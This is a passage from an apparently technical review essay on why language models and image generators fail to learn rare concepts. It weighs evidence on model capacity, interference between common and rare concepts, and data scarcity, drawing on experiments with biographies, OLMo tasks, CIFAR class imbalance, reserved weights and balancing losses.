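To measure the threshold share, Gu and colleagues sorted 10,000 people into 100 groups, some of which appeared far more often than others, and made biographies 1% of the text. For each model, they found the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80%. That group's share fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152. A model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare, since $10^{1.152}\approx 14$, which is a little less than the 19 times the theory predicts. Learning a fact ten times as rare requires a model about seven times as large.

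They then looked for the same pattern in released models, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from the public database Wikidata. They used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia page as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in the training text, which nobody outside the companies can count. A model's threshold was the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, though the exponent differed between families.

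The PopQA result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it. Page views measure what people look up, which may not match what web pages mention, and larger models could do better for reasons other than storage. The fit is also loose. Gu and colleagues used the fit to estimate the size of GPT-4 from its answers and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

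Learning a procedure can also have a threshold. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues removed every document that mentioned the word "slope" from a collection of mathematical web pages and added worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. Accuracy again jumped as the share of worked examples or the size of the model increased. The training examples covered under 5% of the possible problems, so models that reached 60% accuracy must have learned the procedure. Accuracy jumped in a similar way when the task was to find the largest of 30 numbers, where memorising the answers is impossible.

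### How common concepts undo rare ones

Huang and colleagues argue that a small model fails to learn from rare examples because interference keeps the parameter changes from each example from adding up, even over thousands of exposures. They work this out for the same linear network as in their theorem on utility, where a feature's utility is its share times its strength.

Their Theorem 4 concerns how hard the common concepts push on the network. Let $\delta$ be the part of the average loss that still comes from common concepts, and let $u_1$ be the highest utility of any common feature. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the parameters. For the common concepts together, its size $\lVert g\rVert$ obeys

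$$\lVert g\rVert \le 2\sqrt{u_1\,\delta}$$

Common concepts interfere with rare ones only through what the network has not yet learned about the common ones. If a network is wide enough to cut $\delta$ by a factor of 100, the upper limit on this interference falls by a factor of 10. A narrow network cannot reduce $\delta$ that far because it lacks the capacity to learn the remaining details of the common concepts. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a large $\delta$ allows strong interference but does not guarantee it.

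Proposition 6 then gives the condition under which a rare feature survives. Suppose a network of width $W$ has filled all its places with common features, the weakest of which has utility $u_W$. A batch of rare examples tilts the direction that stores this weakest feature by an angle $\theta$ towards a rare feature with share $p_r$ and strength $s_r$. The average loss changes by

$$\Delta L = (u_W - p_r s_r)\,\sin^2\theta$$

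A tilt toward the rare feature raises the average loss if that feature has the lower utility, and later updates reverse it. If the rare feature has the higher utility, the tilt lowers the loss, and training increases it until the rare feature has taken the other feature's place.

In the earlier example with three concepts, the rare concept's best feature has a utility of 0.0100. At width 12, the weakest stored feature has a utility of 0.0110, so training keeps pushing the rare feature out. At width 13, the rare feature stays, because the common feature that would otherwise take the last place has a utility of only 0.0089. Ranking features by utility gives the same cut-off, so interference is how training enforces the capacity limit, rather than a separate cause.

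A network with a single neuron and two concepts shows why the spacing between rare examples matters. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the neuron's direction and the common concept. A rare example increases $\theta$ and a common one reduces it. When $\theta$ is small, each common update multiplies it by $1-2\eta$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update. With a learning rate of 0.01, the neuron retains 82% of what it gained from a rare example after ten common updates, but only 13% after a hundred. If the next rare example arrives after a thousand, almost none of the gain is left.

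The gap between examples of a rare concept can be long. If a concept appears in one of every ten million pictures, a generator that trains on 2,048 pictures per update would receive an example about once every 4,900 updates. Adding more data in the same proportions leaves that gap unchanged and only prolongs the sequence of gains and losses.

Huang and colleagues checked this in small networks that learned 32 tasks at once. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 updates at a time, then supplied the missing examples all at once, which kept the task's overall share of the training data constant. In narrow networks, the trace of the rare task rose each time the examples appeared and fell almost to zero before they appeared again. Wide networks kept part of each gain and built on it. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help the narrow networks with the tasks they had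 failed to learn.

### Invented tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues repeated the test in OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. They trained versions with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added two tasks that appear nowhere else. For these tasks, they picked 100 words at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of the words and had to produce one of two other words, depending on whether the first word's number was smaller. In the addition task, it had to produce the word for the sum of the two numbers, wrapping around to 0 after 99.

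Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. Testing on the other half shows whether a model has learned the hidden numbers or only memorised pairs. In the rarest setting, the training data contained one example per ten batches. A batch for the comparison task is about four million tokens.

Larger models learned both tasks at shares where smaller ones failed, including on unseen pairs. On the addition task, only larger models with a high enough share went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones. The architecture could easily handle both tasks, so a small model's failure is better explained by what else it had to learn than by the difficulty of comparing two numbers.

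Comparing the models at equal skill on ordinary text gives the most useful result for the dispute over data and capacity. With ten to a hundred comparison examples per batch, models of every size followed nearly the same curve, so larger models only reached the same point sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models dropped off the curve one after another, and their loss on the task levelled out. The same task therefore looked limited by data at ten examples per batch but by capacity at one. The theory predicts this levelling out, but a run of 50,000 updates cannot prove that the smaller models would never improve.

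To isolate interference, Huang and colleagues gave every model the same overall share of comparison examples but grouped them differently: one in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, up to a hundred in every hundredth. Short gaps between these batches made almost no difference, but longer gaps left the model with a higher loss on the task. What a model learns therefore depends partly on the gaps between examples as well as their share, although in a shuffled corpus the share largely determines the gaps.

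They also measured the interference directly. They found the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task and the direction in which those neurons would have to change to improve at it. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the one in which training on ordinary text was changing the same neurons. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the model with a billion parameters.

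Ordinary text therefore barely changes the task's direction in the larger model but keeps disturbing it in the smaller one. The positive sign doesn't quite fit the theory, since a push in the right direction should help. Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity in the small model to random collisions. The wide swings from batch to batch support this explanation better than the average does. The measurement covers one task, three model sizes and a selected set of neurons, so I would treat it as support for the mechanism more than as proof.

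Spare capacity also mattered in a separate study of forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) trained small models on English and Spanish text, then on Spanish alone. A model with spare capacity could keep its English if the later training also included text it had generated itself. Even with that text, a model already close to full capacity could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

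### Obscure facts in released models

Experimenters can control a concept's exact share of the training data only in models they train themselves, and those are small. The evidence for models that people use is correlational and goes back to two studies from 2022 and 2023. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents mentioning its subject. Mallen and colleagues compiled PopQA and found that models were reliable only on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy on rare facts increased steadily with the logarithm of model size.

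Newer measurements cover far larger models and show the same dependence on size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested models from many developers on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, including 93 models with public parameter counts between 135 million and 1.6 trillion. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Some of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. For them, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token, as one would expect if storage is the limit.

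Newer language models generally train on more text than older ones of the same size, so if more text were enough, they should recall more obscure facts. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain in recall at a fixed size was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models did improve quickly on reasoning tests over the same period.

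This evidence has limits. The upper end of the 95% interval is 0.33 points a month, which would add up to about 11 points over the whole period, or two thirds of the gain from a tenfold larger model. The questions also favour larger models by design, because their difficulty levels depend on which of six reference models of increasing capability could answer them, and the test leaves out questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The mix of training text also changed over those three years, so this is only a rough stand-in for proportional growth.

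Smith and colleagues studied both model size and topic rarity by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right. Among 16 models with known sizes, size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in the scores, and the number of works on the topic accounted for another 18%.

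The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on the rarer topic of rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on school dropout. Larger models also recalled more obscure references within a topic. The references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations in the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 in the 405-billion-parameter version.

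Smith and colleagues found a much less abrupt change than the biography experiment did. As models shrink, more of their references are real papers with a wrong year or journal, and only the smallest models produce references that are almost entirely invented. In the curve that Smith and colleagues fitted, a model about twice as large makes up for a topic with a tenth as many works, whereas the biography experiment calls for one seven times as large. Part of the reason is that a topic with more papers also has more papers to remember, so each one need not come up ten times as often. Gu and colleagues had warned that thresholds would be less sharp in real data, where some facts are harder than others.

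One of the study's authors co-founded the checking service, but the other four compared the service with human judges, who agreed with it 94% of the time. A bigger problem is that the study did not vary the training data. Smith and colleagues used published works as a proxy for frequency in the training text, and they say that only controlled training runs could show that frequency is the cause.

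*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also found partial recall when it tested language models on obscure facts for which reliable sources give more than one answer. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented answers only 5% of the time on average, and the best model with over a trillion parameters did so 52% of the time. Strong models usually gave at least one accepted answer. A model can therefore store the best-known version of something rare and miss the rest. Similarly, an image generator might draw one common form of a regional costume and never the others.

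### From facts to pictures

The parts of this account about training should also apply to image generators, which likewise minimise an average loss and update one limited set of parameters for both common and rare concepts. The numbers, such as the factor of 14 for a tenfold larger model, may not apply, because web pictures may follow a different power law from web text.

More pictures of a concept can also add new information about it, while more sentences stating a person's birthplace only repeat the first. One photograph of banku shows a single serving from one angle, in one light, and a model needs others to separate the dish from the plate. The biography experiments therefore removed almost every way in which a concept could be limited by data. They show that a capacity limit can exist on its own, but not how often it is the main problem for pictures.

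Invented facts are also arbitrary and have almost nothing in common with one another, whereas pictures have a great deal in common. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) distinguishes rules, which transfer from case to case, from facts, which a language model has to store one by one. By this distinction, an image generator can learn most of what it needs for a rare dish as rules from pictures of other things.

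A shared rule doesn't remove the threshold, since the slope and comparison tasks, which require a rule, also had one. The deciding factor is whether common material teaches the same rule. Thousands of other dumplings in training images show how dough looks, but ordinary text doesn't contain the secret numbers for 100 random words.

There is some evidence that larger datasets favour general knowledge over details of single examples. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, memorisation of individual passages rose with the size of the dataset until the model reached capacity, then fell as the model replaced details of those passages with more general knowledge. A given model generalised best when trained on the largest dataset. If image generators behave the same way, more data would improve their pictures of dumplings in general, but they might lose what they had retained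 from a few photographs of a rare kind.

The results on biographies apply most directly to the link between the word "banku" and the dumpling it names, because that link is as arbitrary as an invented birthplace.

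## Controlled experiments with image generators

To create rare classes for a controlled experiment, Hong and colleagues removed pictures from several standard labelled datasets. One of these, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes with 500 training pictures each, all 32 pixels square. They kept all 500 pictures of the first class, slightly fewer of the second, and so on down to five of the last, which left about 11,000 pictures. They then trained a diffusion model on these pictures, using class labels instead of captions.

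They scored the results mainly by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate network, already trained to recognise objects, turns every real and every generated picture into a list of features. FID then compares the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m_r$ and $m_g$ are the average features of the real and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariances, which describe how the features vary. A lower FID is better. A model can get a high FID because its pictures look wrong or because they all look alike. FID also tends to be higher for small sets of pictures, so the FID for part of a dataset is not comparable with the FID for the whole.

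On a set of celebrity faces with 100 women for every man, ordinary training gave an FID of 7.143 for women and 16.425 for men. With 50 women for every man, the FID for men improved to 14.808. This change doubled the number of men and roughly doubled their share of the set, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

How hard a class is to generate depends on more than its frequency. On the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the classes of medium frequency had a worse FID (19.7) than the rarest ones (15.9). Hong and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty between classes.

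### The pruning test

The main empirical evidence for unequal capacity is a test on a model trained on unbalanced CIFAR-100. Hong and colleagues first measured the training loss on each class and found it similar for common and rare classes. They then pruned the model by setting the 10% of parameters with the smallest magnitudes to zero, and measured the loss again. It rose by a few percent at most, with the largest increases in the rare classes. They attribute this to the common classes using the larger parameters and leaving only smaller ones for the rare classes, which pruning removes first.

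The similar training losses are hard to reconcile with this explanation. In the linear network described earlier, a concept that the network leaves out has a high loss even on its own training pictures. Here the network denoises the five pictures of its rarest class about as well as the 500 pictures of its most common class, yet it draws new examples of the rare class badly. A shortage of examples therefore seems a more likely cause. The losses are only rough evidence, because a class with plain backgrounds is easier to denoise than one with cluttered backgrounds, regardless of how common each class is.

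The pruning result fits both accounts. A network that has memorised five pictures may store them in many small parameter changes, and pruning small parameters would damage these before general features. A useful control would be a network trained on five pictures of every class. If pruning damaged its classes just as easily, the small number of pictures would explain the result without any competition for capacity.

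### The theorem about dominated updates

The theoretical evidence is the two-class theorem mentioned at the start. Hong and colleagues assume that, for a given parameter matrix, each training example of a class contributes a gradient drawn from a normal distribution. The average gradients of the two classes, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, have the same length $\mu$ but differ in direction by an angle $\theta$. Individual gradients scatter around their class's average with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction.

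Let $G$ be the sum of the gradients from $N_1$ common and $N_2$ rare examples, with $N = N_1 + N_2$. The common class dominates the update if $G$ lies closer in angle to $\mu_1$ than to $\mu_2$, which happens when $G\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)$ is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = (N_1-N_2)\,\mu^2(1-\cos\theta), \qquad \text{variance} = 2N\sigma^2\mu^2(1-\cos\theta)$$

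Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the expected proportion of matrices that the common class dominates:

$$\Pi = \Phi\left(\frac{(2a-1)\,\mu\sqrt{2N(1-\cos\theta)}}{2\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The algebra is right, and $\Pi$ does rise with $N$ at a fixed ratio.

If common examples outnumber rare ones 100 to 1, the average gradients are perpendicular, and $\mu$ is $0.02\sigma$ (a value chosen only for illustration), the common class dominates about 67% of the matrices with 1,010 examples. With 10,100 examples in the same proportions, it dominates about 92%.

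But $N$ in this formula is the number of gradients that the training program adds together before it changes the parameters. The theorem adds up the gradients for all the examples in the dataset, whereas Hong and colleagues trained with batches of 64. With $N = 64$, the formula gives about 54%, whatever the size of the dataset. The full 300,000 updates use 19.2 million gradients, and that total doesn't depend on the size of the dataset either. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect larger batches or longer training to make dominance more consistent, but not much of a reason to expect a larger corpus to do so. Hong and colleagues did not test the effect of a larger corpus by training on larger sets in the same proportions.

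The assumption that both average gradients have the same length also fails as training goes on, so the theorem describes the beginning of training much better than the end. When training settles, the total gradient is close to zero, so the summed gradients of the two classes must nearly cancel. If common examples outnumber rare ones 100 to 1, the average gradient of the rare examples is then about 100 times as long as that of the common ones.

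Even at the beginning, dominated updates are a poor measure of stored capacity. The formula does not count bits or features. An update towards the common class may improve a feature that both classes use, and Hong and colleagues note that $\Pi$ falls as the classes become more alike. A matrix could be updated towards the common class at every step and still hold most of what the rare class needs.

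### Balancing losses

Before Hong and colleagues, researchers had mostly tried to help rare classes by changing the loss. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models*, found that rare classes suffer from mode collapse, which means that the model draws much the same picture again and again. For each training picture with label $y$, their method also has the network estimate the noise as if the picture had another label $y'$, chosen at random. It then adds a penalty that is roughly

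$$t\,\tau\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,y')\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls the estimates for different classes together, most strongly at high noise levels, where a picture has little more than a rough layout. Rare classes can then borrow variety from common ones. Taken too far, the penalty would produce a network that ignores the label, so the method blocks part of the gradient to prevent this.

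Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) transfer knowledge more selectively in *Long-tailed Diffusion Models with Oriented Calibration*. A noisy picture could have come from several clean ones. Their method picks another picture from the same batch, favouring those that could plausibly have produced the same noisy version. If that picture's class is at least as common as the original's, the network learns to denoise towards that picture instead.

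Rodriguez and colleagues instead push classes apart with a contrastive loss, which separates the network's internal representations of pictures from different classes and draws together those from the same class. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Can Contrastive Learning Improve Class-Imbalanced Diffusion Model?*, also use contrastive losses to make pictures of rare classes more varied. If pulling classes together and pushing them apart can both help, the success of a balancing loss does little to explain why rare classes fail. However, Qin and colleagues apply their penalty to the network's output, while Rodriguez and colleagues apply theirs to one of its inner layers.

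Rodriguez and colleagues also say that relative imbalance contributes significantly to the overlap they found between rare and common classes, and that scarce data alone does not explain it. They visually compare a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 with one trained on an unbalanced version, in which airplanes outnumber trucks by 100 to 1. Cutting the trucks from 5,000 to 50 changes both their number and their share of the data, so the comparison alone can't support the claim.

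### Reserving weights for rare classes

Hong and colleagues' own method sets part of the network aside for rare classes from the start. It divides each weight matrix $W$ into two parts:

$$W = W^g + BA$$

$W^g$ is a full-sized matrix for common classes and general knowledge. The reserved part is the product of $B$, a tall, thin matrix, and $A$, a short, wide one. For a 256 × 256 matrix, Hong and colleagues usually make $B$ 25 columns wide and $A$ 25 rows high, so the reserved part has 12,800 adjustable numbers, compared with 65,536 in $W^g$. They divide only the matrices in the second half of the network because the earlier layers tend to hold more general features.

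Splitting the matrices does not by itself decide which classes use which part. For that, the training program has the network estimate the noise twice, once with both parts and once with $W^g$ alone, and adds the squared difference between the two estimates to the loss, multiplied by a weight. The weight for class $y$ is

$$\frac{C N_y}{\sum_c N_c} - \frac{C}{N_y\sum_c 1/N_c}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $N_c$ is the number of pictures of class $c$. The first term is the consistency loss and the second is the diversity loss. With two classes at 100 to 1, the weight is about +1.96 for the common class and −1.96 for the rare one. Training therefore makes the reserved part irrelevant to common pictures and important to rare ones. With equal classes, the weight is zero and the extra loss disappears.

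After training, the program multiplies $B$ by $A$ and adds the product to $W^g$. The resulting matrix is the same size as the original, so the model is no larger and generates images just as fast.

Hong and colleagues' method lowered the overall FID from 10.163 with ordinary training to 7.519 on a version of CIFAR-100 with a 100 to 1 class imbalance. Most of that drop came from Zhang and colleagues' oriented calibration, which Hong and colleagues used as the base loss.

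| Training method | Commonest third | Middle third | Rarest third | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.068 | 15.660 | 22.188 | 10.163 |
| Class-balancing loss | 12.585 | 14.042 | 20.667 | 10.051 |
| Oriented calibration | 11.731 | 13.133 | 21.053 | 8.309 |
| Oriented calibration with reserved weights | 11.713 | 13.043 | 18.729 | 7.519 |
| The same model without its reserved part | 11.923 | 14.872 | 29.357 | 13.712 |

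Reserved weights account for the drop from 8.309 to 7.519, about 30% of the overall improvement. They account for about two thirds of the improvement in the rarest third of classes and barely change the others. On the faces, oriented calibration lowered the FID for men from 16.425 to 13.962, and adding reserved weights lowered it to 12.788. The FID for women also improved slightly, from 7.143 to 6.815.

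This result is the best support for the allocation account from an image generator. The training pictures are the same, the finished network is the same size, and the benefit goes almost entirely to the rare classes. The extra parameters during training do not seem to explain the benefit. Using Qin and colleagues' loss as the base, Hong and colleagues also tested the same division of the matrices without the consistency and diversity losses. The FID was 10.231, slightly worse than without the division.

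The last row of the table shows that the model draws rare classes very badly without its reserved part. This confirms that the reserved part holds the knowledge Hong and colleagues meant it to hold. But the diversity loss trains the network to behave that way, so the result is not evidence of where an ordinary network stores its knowledge of rare classes.

Reserved weights may instead help by protecting rare classes from interference, as in the language models of the previous section, even if the network has spare capacity. The most common third of classes got no measurably worse when the rarest third improved, which is easier to explain if capacity was not scarce. But the three-concept example showed that a common concept can lose very little when a rare one gains a good deal, so noise could be hiding a small loss in the common classes.

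The small reserved part may instead prevent overfitting. A class with five pictures has to share most of its description with other classes and can make only a limited number of its own adjustments, which may leave less room to memorise those pictures. In that case the method would be addressing a shortage of data. Hong and colleagues tried networks of three different widths and depths, and their method did better each time, but they report only overall FIDs for these. A more direct test of scarce capacity would be to check whether ordinary training closes the gap between common and rare classes as the network grows.

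They also acknowledge that their method struggles when a class has fewer than ten pictures, because that is too few to train the reserved weights. About 15 of the 100 classes in unbalanced CIFAR-100 have fewer than ten pictures under their recipe.

### Repeated pictures and altered pictures

One comparison method in the same experiments draws every class equally often during training, which raises the share of the rare classes without adding new pictures. If limited model capacity were holding back the rare classes, this should have helped, though Hong and colleagues do not discuss the result in these terms. Instead, overall FID worsened from 10.163 to 11.432 on unbalanced CIFAR-100 and from 10.697 to 12.332 on unbalanced CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues also warn that such resampling easily does harm.

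Another method, augmentation, trains the model on randomly altered copies of the pictures. This adds variety without changing any class's share of the data, and it lowered the FID to 9.482 and 9.266 on the two sets. Both results suggest that these rare classes are data-limited. However, the FID figures cover all classes together, so equal sampling may have improved the rare classes a little while harming the common ones, which the model then saw less often.

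Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, offer an explanation of why repetition can backfire. They worked out mathematically how a simplified diffusion model learns a mixture of two classes. The model first gets better at drawing new examples of a class, then starts to copy its training pictures. When a class is scarcer, the improvement comes later and the copying starts sooner. Changing the sampling rate of each class can close the gap between the classes in one stage only by widening it in the other, so no single stopping time suits both classes.

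In their model, the variety within a class affects when the network learns it more than the class's frequency does, and the network learns more varied classes first. To check this, they trained ordinary diffusion models on sets of 8,000 small clothing pictures. Each set combined sneakers, the class with the least pixel variation, with one other class, and the share of sneakers ranged from less than half to more than half. The more the other class's pictures varied, the sooner the models tended to copy it, as the theory predicts. The imbalance in these runs never exceeded 3 to 1, so they provide little evidence about how variety and frequency compare at 100 to 1.

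Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation, based on a shortage of data, in *Class-frequency Guided Noise Schedule for Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model struggles to learn the right denoising direction in regions with few training pictures, and those regions are large for a rare class. Adding noise spreads the pictures out and fills some of the gaps, but common classes benefit more. If this explanation is right, new pictures of a rare class would help by filling more of those gaps, even if the class's share of the training data stayed the same.

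### Rare combinations in captioned pictures

*Imbalance in Balance* tests models that are much closer to a commercial generator. They were trained on 31 million images of 512×512 pixels, with captions that average 100 words and name about 20,000 different things. When an image should combine two concepts, a vision-language model checks whether the first is present, whether the second is present, and whether their relationship matches the caption. The image counts as a success only if it passes all three checks.

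In the test of dataset size, a model whose training data had included neither concept of a pair was trained for 20,000 more steps on pictures of the two concepts.

| Pair | Common pictures | Rare pictures | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
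| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Training on five times as many pictures in the same proportions made no clear difference. Removing 99% of the piano pictures nearly tripled the success rate, even though the number of submarine pictures stayed at 150. This experiment is the closest so far to a direct test of proportional growth in an image generator, and its result supports the capacity argument.

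The test is small, though. Each percentage comes from 25 captions, so 16% and 20% are four and five successes. Across both pairs, the smaller unbalanced sets gave 11 successes out of 50 and the larger ones gave 10. A test this small could miss a true improvement of more than ten percentage points. Balancing had a much clearer effect, with 30 successes out of 50.

About one training example in 101 shows a submarine in the 100-to-1 sets, compared with one in two in the balanced set. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the balanced model trained on submarines about 50 times as often as either unbalanced model. Increasing the number of submarine pictures from 30 to 150 therefore made little difference when the number of exposures stayed the same, but many more exposures to the same 150 pictures made a large difference. Scarce capacity would produce this pattern, but so would interference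 or training that was too short for the rare concept. A modern generator is unlikely to have run out of capacity while learning a few thousand pictures of two things.

Raising a concept's share of the training data without adding new pictures worked here but seems to have failed in Hong and colleagues' resampling. This may be partly because 150 submarine pictures give a model more to learn from than five examples of a CIFAR class. The scoring also differs. A generator that draws nearly the same submarine every time can pass a test of whether a submarine is present, while FID gets worse when pictures lack variety.

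### Model size and the balancing loss

To test the effect of model size, *Imbalance in Balance* trained models with 100 million, 200 million, 500 million and one billion parameters from scratch on the same 31 million pictures. The models' ability to combine concepts improved much more slowly above 200 million parameters. The paper's supplement reports that the models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters drew pictures with very similar structure from the same prompt and starting noise. It concludes that, beyond a certain model size, the dataset influences the picture more than the model's capacity does.

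A picture of a generic dumpling might have the same layout as a convincing picture of banku but different details, and both might be marked correct on a question about whether the dish is present. The model size at which gains slow down probably also depends on the corpus, as the paper acknowledges. A model with 200 million parameters has about six for each of 31 million pictures, and a model would need about 38 billion to match that ratio on LAION-5B. Nobody has shown that the size at which gains slow down grows in proportion to the corpus, but a result from 31 million pictures can't establish that 200 million parameters are enough for several billion pictures.

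The remedy in *Imbalance in Balance* is a loss that gives more weight to rare concepts without counting them. Training programs for text-to-image models commonly hide some captions, so that the network also learns to estimate noise without one. In an unbalanced corpus, this captionless estimate leans towards common concepts. Where it is badly wrong, the picture is more likely to show something rare. The new loss multiplies the usual squared error by

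$$D = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\rVert^{0.8}$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the missing caption. The program calculates $D$ separately for each region of the picture, so a rare greenfinch can count for more than the common koala beside it.

The paper derives this weight from a distance described as inversely proportional to a concept's frequency, but the derivation does not quite show this. If the frequencies $\varphi$ of all concepts add up to one, the distance for a concept contains the factor $1-\varphi$. This factor is larger for rarer concepts, but it is practically 1 at frequencies of both one in ten thousand and one in ten million. The measurements are more persuasive, since rare concepts in the test pictures did generally have larger distances. Rare concepts also had a higher ordinary diffusion loss, which suggests that the model had not fitted them well.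 In Hong and colleagues' network, by contrast, the training losses were similar.

In a model with one billion parameters, trained for four passes over the data, the new loss raised the success rate on LC-Mis, an existing benchmark of awkward combinations, from 46.21% to 62.89%. On a new benchmark that pairs common concepts with ones at least 100 times rarer, the rate rose from 44% to 57%. Using the loss only in the last pass gave 51.82% on LC-Mis and 46% on the new benchmark, so late correction helped little with rare concepts. In a smaller comparison, weights based directly on concept frequency raised success from 33.3% to 49.3%, and the new loss raised it to 65.7%. Part of that lead may not come from better balance, because the new loss also emphasises regions that are hard to predict for reasons other than rarity, such as fine detail.

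### Whether the two studies conflict

Hong and colleagues blame the way capacity is divided among classes, while *Imbalance in Balance* concludes that capacity matters little beyond a certain size. The two papers use "capacity" differently. In *Imbalance in Balance*, it means the number of parameters. Hong and colleagues are concerned with which classes determine the values of those parameters, and their method leaves the finished network the same size. A network could have plenty of parameters and still learn rare classes badly because common ones account for most of its updates. A larger model might then help only a little, while reserved weights or a balancing loss would help a good deal, as they did in these papers.

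The two studies also test different failures. Hong and colleagues prompt for one rare class at a time, while *Imbalance in Balance* pairs a rare concept with a common one that never appeared with it in training. A model might draw a good submarine alone but fail to draw it when the prompt also includes a piano. The three-question score does not distinguish this failure from never having learned to draw a submarine. Success did rise with the frequency of the concepts involved, so weak learning of rare concepts is probably part of the problem. But the size comparison does not show whether a model with a billion parameters draws a greenfinch better than one with 100 million.

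Most of Hong and colleagues' experiments use pictures of 32 or 64 pixels, class labels and at most 100 classes, but a few go somewhat further. On 8,142 species of plants and animals, with a class imbalance of 500 to 1, reserved weights gave a lower FID (6.82) than oriented calibration (7.67), while Qin and colleagues' loss did worse than ordinary training. On captioned pictures of birds, reserved weights lowered the FID from 24.62 to 22.64. Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on an unbalanced collection of paintings. Eight people compared the resulting pictures of rare styles, and they preferred reserved weights to ordinary fine-tuning in 151 of 214 trials.

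A rare concept in a web corpus can have far more examples than the rarest class in any of these sets, but a far smaller share of the total. The rarest class in unbalanced CIFAR-100 has five pictures, about one in 2,200 of the total. A dish that accounts for one in ten million pictures in a corpus of ten billion has 1,000. These experiments therefore probably exaggerate the shortage of data and understate the competition from common concepts.

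## Frequency counts in released image models

Repeating those experiments at the scale of a commercial generator would be very expensive, because the whole model would have to be retrained for each number of pictures tried. Verma and colleagues estimate that using this method to find out how many pictures of one concept a generator needs could cost about $10 million. A cheaper approach is to take a released model, count how often each concept occurs in its training data, and compare the counts with how well the model draws or recognises each concept.

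### Counting a concept in billions of pairs

The quickest way to count a concept is to search the captions. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues reduced the words in each caption to their dictionary forms and indexed which captions contain which words. For a concept such as "letter opener", they searched for captions that contain both words anywhere in the text.

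A caption can name something that the picture does not show. When Verma and colleagues searched LAION's captions for the names of people and artists, only about 60% of the pictures they found showed the person or the artist's style.

Captions also leave things out. In a random sample of 100,000 pictures from LAION2B-en, a face-recognition program found ten celebrities 120 times, and the caption named the person in only six of those cases. The omissions make up 95% of the matches, though Verma and colleagues treat them as negligible because they are a tiny fraction of the 100,000 pictures. Some matches are probably false, since 52 were of Abraham Lincoln, which would put him in one of every 1,900 pictures in the corpus. Captions omit everyday things such as shoes and trees even more often, so caption counts probably make a corpus look less skewed than it is.

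Udandarao and colleagues therefore also searched the pictures. They used an image tagger, RAM++, and short descriptions written by GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each picture shows each concept. They accepted a tag only at a probability of 0.7 or more, which misses some pictures but avoids many false matches. For each concept, they then counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched.

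They also counted misaligned pairs, in which none of the thousands of concepts on their list appears in both the caption and the picture. These made up 5% of LAION-400M, whose makers had used a model to discard badly matched pairs, and 36% of YFCC-15M, a collection of photographs from Flickr. When they checked 200 pairs from each corpus by hand, they got 7% and 40.5%. The test is lenient, because one shared concept is enough to pass. A photograph of banku captioned "lunch on the table" would count as aligned if the tagger detected the table.

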